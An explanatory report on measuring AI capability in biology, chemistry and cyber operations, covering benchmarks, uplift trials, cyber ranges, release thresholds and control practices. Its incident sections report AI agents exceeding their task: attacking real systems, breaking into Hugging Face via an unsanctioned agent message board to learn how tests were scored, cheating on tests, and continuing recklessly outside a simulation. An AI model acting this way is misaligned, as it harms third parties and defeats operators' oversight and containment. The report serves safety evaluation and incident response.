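The best-known question set in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), published in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and covers practical knowledge that a vaccine researcher and an attacker would both need. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the full test has 279 questions. Of these, 172 need an image, so a text-only model can attempt 107.

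*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which used VCT and several similar tests, describes questions with four to ten statements each. To get a question right, the model has to pick out all the true statements. With five statements there are 32 possible answers, so guessing rarely works.

For the human baseline, experts answered questions in their own field that they had not seen before. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. They scored 21.1% on the text-only questions. The format explains much of why this score seems so low, because someone who judges each of six statements correctly 77% of the time will get all six right only about 21% of the time, if the errors are independent.

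In 2025 the best model outscored 94% of the virologists, even within their own specialities. The result is narrow because the test doesn't allow virologists to ask a colleague, look at the cells again or repeat part of the work, as they normally would after a failed experiment.

Question sets also become less informative as models improve. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a statistical method to estimate how hard each task is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. They found that many tasks in these benchmarks no longer provide any information about the best models. Recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks, which researchers think matter most for real-world risk. An average over all the tasks would partly hide these gains.

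### DualChem, a question set in chemistry

On October 28, 2026, Scale AI, which sells training data and model tests, announced DualChem. It is the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale and the Center signed in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject. Specialists from the Center and other agencies advised on the scope and on how to classify the questions.

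Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, describes 600 questions on topics such as designing, making and purifying molecules. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and doctoral-level evaluators reviewed each one before it was included. Each question could plausibly come from a student having trouble with an experiment or from someone who intends harm. Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't learn them in training, but this also makes them hard for outsiders to check.

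Scale tested more than 30 models. On average they answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also ran a small uplift comparison, in which people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one. The 16-point gain is large, but the announcement does not give the number of participants, so it is hard to know how much could be luck.

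In DualChem, models often identified a question as dual-use and then answered it anyway. Their ratings of how dangerous a question was agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings. Sehwag told FedScoop that she had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. These results are a warning to any developer whose main safeguard is the model's own judgement, although a model that refused every ambiguous question would be of little use to chemists.

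### How to design an uplift study

Uplift studies borrow most of their methods from medical trials. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, start from four kinds of validity that social scientists already use. Roughly, these are whether the statistics support the conclusion, whether the model caused the difference, whether the task measures the right ability, and whether the result would hold elsewhere. They add the principle that other people should be able to check and repeat the work. In practice, a study goes through these steps:

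1. The researchers write a threat profile like those in AI 800-1. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from a Washington think tank, recommends also naming the bottleneck that the model might remove.
2. They recruit people who resemble the actor. Hong and colleagues took adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so they were probably better prepared than a random member of the public.
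3. They divide the participants at random, so that talent and motivation are spread evenly on average. In Hong's trial an independent statistician did this with public random numbers that NIST generates.
4. They give the control group everything except the model, because the aim is to measure marginal risk. Hong's control group had search engines, scientific papers and YouTube, while filters blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results.
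5. They allow enough time and teach people to use the model. Hong's participants had 39 sessions of four hours each, after a four-hour course on working with AI models.
6. They choose a harmless task. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recommend one that is safe even when people make mistakes, too hard for most people without AI, and similar to what the actor would have to do. It should also divide into parts that people can attempt separately, so that someone who fails on the first day can still provide data on the second.
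7. They fix the scoring in advance and hide from the scorers who had the model. Hong's team registered its main outcome before the trial began, and staff assessed coded samples from both groups mixed together. The team did lower one pass mark after the trial, but before it learned who had been in which group.
8. They calculate how many people they need.

NIST's draft on evaluating uplift, SP 2400-801, came out after all the trials described below. Until then, researchers had worked out their own rules. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 of them about the difficulties. The paper describes emerging solutions, including shared libraries of standard tasks and testing systems with fixed, numbered versions. Fixed versions would help because the treatment tends to change during the trial. New models came out in the middle of both Hong's study and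 Zhang's, and both teams gave participants access to them.

### A worked example, with invented numbers

Suppose 120 beginners attempt a harmless laboratory task. Sixty have a model and the internet, and 21 of them succeed (35%). The other sixty have only the internet, and 12 succeed (20%). The estimated uplift is the difference, 15 percentage points. As a ratio it is 1.75.

Another 120 people would give a somewhat different answer, and the standard error estimates how much such differences typically vary by chance. For two groups with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₀ and sizes *n*₁ and *n*₀, it is

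√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*₀ ) = √( 0.35 × 0.65/60 + 0.20 × 0.80/60 ) ≈ 0.080.

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about −1 to 31 points. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. This interval includes zero, so the researchers would have to report "no significant difference". But it also includes 30 points, which would mean that the model more than doubled the success rate.

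Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the true rates were 20% and 35%, a study with 60 people in each group would find a significant difference slightly less than half the time. To reach the conventional 80% power, it would need almost 140 people in each group. The width of the confidence interval shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so it would take 240 people in each group to halve it. If the rates stayed the same, the interval would then run from 7 to 23 percentage points.

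### Trials on paper

Most uplift studies don't involve laboratory work, because it is much easier to have people answer questions or write plans. Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio (a biosecurity non-profit) and two universities, gave novices difficult problems from eight biology benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks, usually one each, either with models or without.

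Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks where that comparison was available. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with dual-use relevance.

The ratio does not show the starting level. Rises from 5% to 21% and from 20% to 83% are both roughly fourfold, but they would mean very different things. The results on the written questions also come from only ten people, and a few participants found some of the public questions online. Still, the whole interval is far above 1, and these problems seem unlikely to explain all of the increase.

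The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them. Some novices must have rejected correct answers or prompted the models in ways that produced worse ones. So a benchmark score can overstate how well a novice would do with a model's help, even when the task is only to write down an answer.

Developers have run their own trials, also mostly on paper. In January 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, with and without GPT-4. The model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic later tested novices on planning how to acquire biological weapons. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift in those trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also note that earlier uplift studies were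 extremely small, some with eight to ten participants.

Anthropic's 2026 system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with 33 doctoral-level biologists. Those with AI models scored 0.64 out of 1 on plans for a catastrophic scenario, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was significant, though the graders considered none of the plans fully workable. In all of these cases the developer designed the test of its own product, but a company that wanted to hide a danger would be unlikely to have published the Mythos Preview result.

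### Trials at the bench

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Over three days they had to put a gene into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it.

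The apparent tripling could be due to chance, because a gap at least this large in the model's favour would occur about a quarter of the time even if the model made no difference. Staff also helped participants who got stuck. The researchers' observations are more useful than the pilot's numerical result. In an earlier version of the study, a chatbot that could handle video and speech often told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

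Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should stop seeking statistical significance and instead describe how people use a model and where they fail. They argued that people differ too much and that the studies will always be too small. That seems too pessimistic, since a government deciding how seriously to take a model needs some idea of the size of the effect. But Hong and colleagues, who built the kind of trial that Romero-Severson's group thought impractical, encountered the problem the group had predicted.

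Hong's team, led by the research group Active Site, recruited 153 novices in the summer of 2025. The novices worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together these tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The 77 people in the AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. An industry association of AI developers helped fund the study and was consulted on the design, but had no authority over the design.

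The main outcome was completing all three central tasks, which covered cells, DNA and virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with models reducing the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The trial was less informative than planned because the tasks were too hard. Hong and colleagues had assumed success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. A survey of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, which was also much too high. With a base rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When few people can finish a task even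 with AI, there are few successes to compare, which is a problem for the suggestion by Romero-Severson's group that the ideal task is one almost nobody can finish without AI.

The other measurements mostly favour the models:

- 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the control group. This narrowly missed statistical significance, but among people who attended nearly all the sessions the gap was larger and significant (80% against 63%).
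- People with models finished that task about six days earlier.
- When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.
- A statistical model that pooled all the tasks put the effect on a typical task at 1.4 times, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered. Still, the results together make a modest benefit seem more likely than none.

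### How a model can know so much and help so little

A model can score high on knowledge tests and still show only a weak effect in the laboratory. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that making something takes a correct plan and then competent lab work, and that a model raises the chance of a correct plan from 30% to 90%. If only one person in ten can do the lab work, overall success rises from 3% to 9%. In two groups of 75 people, that is about two successes without the model and seven with it, which is not a significant difference on a standard test. The trial would therefore show no clear effect, even though the model tripled the success rate.

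Hong and colleagues suggest further reasons. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know which question to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Some knowledge, such as what healthy cells look like, is also hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never gave the models a picture. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident in the models, while the control group became more convinced that models would have helped.

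Some people took the trial as proof that hands-on skill is a real barrier, and that alarming benchmark scores therefore exaggerate the danger. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough yet.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task, the only task at which the AI group did worse than the control group, though only slightly. Before starting any physical lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and the right way to join them. This can be done entirely on a computer, so models should be good at it.

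Many people in the AI group who requested the right materials also requested wrong ones, and then used those. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the right ones and only 12 finished the task, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the bench. By the new count, 27 people used the wrong materials in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. That leaves 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 (41%) did.

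Bad choices stopped about 31 people, often after wrong advice from a model, and 17 failed with a plan that should have worked. Better models could remove the larger barrier, bad choices. If all 60 people had started with a correct plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who found the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. It also covers only one of the three central tasks.

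### What newer models change

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled Hong's participants, and handle badly written questions much better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This forecast is plausible, but in November 2026 they still described such a trial as a future one.

Other evidence also suggests that models still struggle with planning. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark from October, tests whether models can produce a complete plan for copying and assembling DNA, whereas most earlier tests covered single steps. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall. It passed 27% of the time on the 50 tasks that required a full laboratory procedure, and failed all ten attempts at 14 of them.

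The models missed checks that an experienced molecular biologist makes routinely, but they rarely failed for lack of basic knowledge. An expert would often catch such an error, while a novice would probably follow the plan and find out weeks later that it had not worked. For the same reason, giving a model ten attempts helps only a user who can tell which one is right.

For that reason, trained people may be the more urgent group to study. Anthropic's 2026 trial found a clear benefit for doctoral-level biologists, but only in written work, and both laboratory trials above used novices. Neither laboratory trial included obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would also have to do. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), by Turner, who spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, reviews how far the field's measurements are from an estimate of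 real-world risk. Hong and colleagues warn against using their own result to estimate the worst that the best models could do.

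## How is ability in offensive cyber operations measured?

Hacking is easier to test directly than weapon-making, because testers can build the target themselves. A model attacks a practice computer, and a program checks whether it got in. In rough order of realism, the tests are questions about security, capture-the-flag exercises, attacks on real software with known flaws, and simulated networks that take dozens of steps to cross. The more realistic tests cost more to build. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) combines five categories of test but does not yet guarantee that its scores carry over to real security work.

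### Knowledge questions

In the most basic tests, a model answers multiple-choice questions, and its score is the share it gets right. These tests cover what a student might learn from a textbook.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both scored 84.8% on WMDP, a well-known set of questions about dangerous knowledge, although Astra scores far higher than Sol on the harder tests described below. OpenAI doesn't count WMDP among its cyber tests and used it only to study whether a model can underperform on purpose.

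### Capture-the-flag exercises

In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), the tester hides a secret string of text, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a program or computer. The model gets the usual security tools and must find the flag. A program compares the model's answer with the real flag, so there is no partial credit and little dispute about the result. But a correct flag doesn't show how the model got it, and NIST found that GPT-5 had copied one from an online write-up.

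A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge tests one skill at a time, such as working out what a program does without its source code. Every challenge also has a weakness to find, while a real attacker often doesn't know whether the target has one.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the Center's British counterpart, has 95 similar narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. The success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the UK government. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks on average and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

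The Center has its own set of 285 difficult challenges, called CTF-Archive. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of them and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%. Each model had a budget of one million weighted tokens. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and the ones it writes are weighted most heavily.) The Center switched off the filters around the American models but left their refusal training in place, so the scores may still somewhat understate their ability.

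GPT-5.5 therefore scores slightly higher than Mythos Preview on both institutes' CTFs. On more demanding tests, Mythos Preview leads by a wide margin, which is a good reason not to judge cyber ability from CTFs alone.

### Attacks on real software

Tests at the third level use flaws in real programs. In most of them, the program's maker has already published and fixed the flaw. The model has to reproduce the flaw or build an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to gain some control over the program. This resembles the work of a criminal who attacks people who haven't installed the latest update. A few tests have the model look for "zero-days", flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about.

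ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Testers check for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. The Center allowed each model 300 messages per flaw and measured the share of milestones reached. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 40.7%.

OpenAI scored the same benchmark more generously. It pooled five attempts at each flaw and gave full marks for reaching the final milestone, so its figures aren't comparable with the Center's. With this scoring, Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning effort.

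OpenAI suspects that memory inflated this score. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which collects OpenAI's figures, gives 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the newer set. The two sets may differ in scoring and difficulty, but Astra's fall from 100% to 39% suggests that the older set had become a poor measure of ability. The relative gap between the two models is also much larger on the newer set.

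Other tests at this level are stricter. ExploitGym has 869 challenges, and a model gets no credit for a challenge unless it runs code on the target through the intended flaw. Astra succeeded on 42.4% of the challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 30.3%.

FrontierCyber, from the testing company Irregular, includes unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. Astra also did better on Hard challenges (39%) than on Medium ones (30%). Some of this may be luck, but human ideas of difficulty seem to be a weak guide to what is hard for a model. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges.

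Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its protections in place, but OpenAI's own experts saw one. They gave Astra a browser's source code, standard tools and up to 64 helper agents, and supervised it only for safety. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a build of the browser, which the experts then found lacked some of the usual protections. It needed 12 more hours to succeed against the official release. The two results may well be compatible, since an attack that takes dozens of agents nearly two days won't succeed in a smaller test.

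### Simulated networks

A real attack on a company involves many steps on many machines. To measure whether a model can carry one out, testers build a cyber range, a private network of computers with accounts, services and weaknesses. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to reach a goal, such as full control of it. UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 computers. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

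Testers can measure how many attacks a model completes or the average number of steps it completes. In a hypothetical cyber range with ten steps, a model must finish each step before trying the next, and its chance of success is the same at every step.

| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all ten | Chance of at least one finish in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
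| 50% | 1.0 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 3% | 25% |
| 90% | 5.9 | 35% | 99% |

A tester who counted only complete attacks would probably report 0 out of 10 for both of the weaker models, and the third model's ability would then seem to appear suddenly. Partial credit shows the improvement from the first model to the second, which gives the tester some warning. Counting only complete attacks hides more progress when attacks have many steps, because a model must succeed at each step about 98% of the time to have an even chance of finishing 32 in a row.

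Partial credit also matters because a person can take over where the model gets stuck. But it can exaggerate the danger, since early steps are often easy and an average gives every step equal weight. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored 32% on ExploitBench without ever reaching the final milestone, which the most capable models reached for about 20 of the 41 flaws. Testers should publish both the partial-credit score and how often the model completes the whole task.

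In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI, and GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. In July, with a limit of 100 million tokens, the best American models averaged 28.5 steps on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and finished in 1 of 10 attempts.

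How far an open model appears to lag behind the best closed models can also depend on whether it is tested on narrow tasks or on ranges. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched a leading closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks, a lag of four months, but only matched one from November 2025 on ranges, a lag of seven months.

The Last Ones is an easy target in some ways because it has a planted route to the goal, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore built harder ranges with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

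GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. It adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start, so the runs don't quite measure a complete attack from scratch. The low price is still worrying, because an attacker who fails can afford to try again many times. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

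### Which tests still separate the best models

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. OpenAI has retired CVE-Bench, a set of published flaws, and its internal CTFs because both were saturated. The Decoder reported in the spring that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had saturated the tests UK AISI was using at the time. The table gives the best recent results for tests whose budgets are at least partly public.

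| Test | Model | Budget | Score | Saturated? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive | GPT-5.5 | 1 million weighted tokens | 70.5% | Not in July 2026 | CAISI |
| ExploitBench | GPT-6 Astra | Five attempts per flaw | 100% | Yes | OpenAI |
| SRE-Bench (analysing programs without their source code) | GPT-6 Astra | Four attempts per program | 99.2% | Yes | OpenAI |
| ExploitGym | GPT-6 Astra | Capped tokens, no time limit | 42.4% | No | noze |
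| The Last Ones | Best US model in July | 100 million tokens per attempt | 7 of 10 | Nearly | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | About $50 for the fastest run | 12 of 12 | For the Astra models | Thesis9 |

SRE-Bench first appeared in OpenAI's system cards in September, and Astra already scored close to the maximum on it. Stanford's 2026 AI Index warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months", as quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

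To track progress as tests become too easy, the Center combines results from several benchmarks into one cyber scale, using a statistical method similar to the one Ellison and colleagues applied to biology tasks. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model has an even chance of completing a task, a model 400 points higher should complete it about 91% of the time. The estimate's reliability depends on the tests used, and for Kimi K3 the Center had only ExploitBench.

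### What the US framework tests

Little is publicly known about the tests in the voluntary framework of August 2026. Stanciuc describes them as assessments of frontier models' offensive cyber abilities, but no official list shows whether they test models on single exercises, real software or whole networks.

Commercial benchmarks show some of what can be tested. In late June, Irregular released one that measures whether models can run code on a remote computer, gain higher privileges and reach a restricted network. The companies Wiz and Vals AI have been working on similar benchmarks. Easier tests no longer distinguish between the best models, so a useful government test would almost certainly need tasks at least this hard, though this is a guess about the classified version.

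### How a test can do damage

A good test of offensive cyber ability has a capable model, with its safeguards off, try to break into computer systems. If the test environment has a weakness, the model may find it. The results can also help real attackers. All but one of the flaws in one of OpenAI's internal tests are zero-days, so OpenAI is withholding the details while the products' makers fix them. Until then, anyone who stole the results would learn ways to break into those products.

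More realistic tests carry more risk. UK AISI gave agents internet access because an attacker would have it. In August 2026 it reported that some of them had used that access against real people and systems, far beyond their task. UK AISI said the exercise involved seven models and 122 runs, and that only a small number went wrong. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests. AISI resumed most of its work around the start of October. Tests with less internet access are safer but may understate what an attacker could do.

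The largest case came in July, when OpenAI agents in a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. This fits a wider pattern of taking shortcuts, which UK AISI found in all five models it checked, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

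Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, but still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly.

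These incidents are also evidence about ability, because models got into systems that nobody had built for a test. Success on a cyber range always leaves some doubt about whether a model could do the same on a real network.

### The key practices of October 2026

The Center, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency responded with ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

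The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. A near-miss is an event that could easily have become a control incident. An agent that follows an attacker's planted instructions doesn't count, because its actions were instructed. The Hugging Face break-in clearly fits the definition. Anthropic's cases are less clear, because the testers had assigned a hacking exercise and wrongly described everything the agent could reach as simulated.

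| Stage | What organisations should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff ready to respond |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors themselves |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify the government; share information publicly |

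The technical controls start from a blunt assumption, that agents will *frequently* find and exploit misconfigurations and other weaknesses. Organisations should therefore:

- give an agent only the access its task needs, and tell it plainly what is out of bounds;
- use computers set up for a single test where possible, and restrict communication between agents to intended channels;
- allow network access only to approved addresses where possible, through a monitored gateway;
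- find and close off ways for an agent to persist after the test or copy a model's weights;
- build the means to stop an agent quickly, and attack the controls themselves before relying on them.

The agencies add that AI systems should help with that last check only where straying out of bounds couldn't harm critical systems.

Several of these measures apply to the summer's failures. Restricted channels deal with the agents' message board, and a list of approved addresses would probably have stopped much of what happened at Anthropic and UK AISI. Clear instructions seem a weaker protection, because Anthropic's testers had given the models a clear but incorrect description of the situation.

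To prepare staff, organisations should run drills, work with outside auditors and evaluators, and give outsiders a way to report that an agent has reached them. They should also set their own criteria for judging how serious an incident is. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now two developers could rate the same escape quite differently.

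## How do test results become a decision about release?

A model's score on a test of hacking or laboratory knowledge doesn't determine whether to release it. The leading developers connect scores to release decisions with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back release.

### What the thresholds are

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open new ones. In biology, High means giving a novice meaningful help with a known threat, while Critical includes helping an expert create a new and highly dangerous one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk from a High model before deploying it. A Critical model also needs safeguards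 during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind identifies the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the smallest set of abilities the model would need to cause that harm. In April 2026, Google added "tracked" levels for significant but less severe risks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has four thresholds. A model reaches the lowest if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A higher threshold covers models that can replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to make a new weapon. The other two cover models in a position to sabotage the organisations that rely on them, and models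 that could automate research or greatly speed it up. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyber attacks, although OpenAI and Google do.

### From a score to a threshold

These definitions are all in words, so someone has to choose tests to stand in for them and decide what score counts as meeting them. OpenAI often sets the threshold at the 80th percentile of experts, meaning the model must do better than about four in five specialists on the same questions. This threshold is easy to explain, but it compares the model with specialists and doesn't show whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Nobody has shown that a model is harmless if it scores 28% on a virology test and dangerous if it scores 31%. For some newer tests, OpenAI set provisional thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, which it admits was difficult.

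The developer also needs a margin, because testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability and the model may improve before the next full assessment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score of 60% on a test would mean a model had reached the threshold. If outsiders might draw out 8 points more than the testers did, and updates might add another 7, the developer should treat a score of 45% as a warning.

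Google calls such an early mark an "alert threshold". When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and makes a plan. The plan is usually to add safeguards, but Google may instead move the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. Moving the threshold is sensible if it was badly placed, but a company in a hurry may also be tempted to move it.

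The size of the margin is mostly guesswork. In an October 2024 review of its own record, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. It also said it couldn't confidently predict how much a model would gain from further scaling.

The developer then has to interpret the results, and good models now pass most of the easy tests that could rule an ability out. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. When the safeguards already exist, applying them often takes less work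 than settling whether the model needs them.

### One release: GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused any work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training of its newest models, prompted by both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later.

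OpenAI assessed biology separately, using four sets of questions about laboratory work to test for High ability. Astra refuses many such questions, so OpenAI also calculated each score counting every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Mark for High | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
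| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The adjustment matters most for tacit knowledge, the hands-on know-how that people rarely write down. On that 60-question test, Astra's scores are equivalent to 38 correct answers before the adjustment and 54 after it, so it refused or sidestepped about 16 questions. Without the adjustment, it would have seemed comfortably below the mark. Counting every refusal as correct probably overstates Astra's ability, but it still got 38 of the other 44 questions right, or 86%.

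Three of the four adjusted scores were above the threshold, and OpenAI treated Astra as having High ability as a precaution, noting that laboratory uplift studies might change this classification. It then tested for Critical ability with four biological prediction tasks, three of them new. Astra fell below the threshold on all four. It came closest on a task about the shells of viruses used in gene therapy, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

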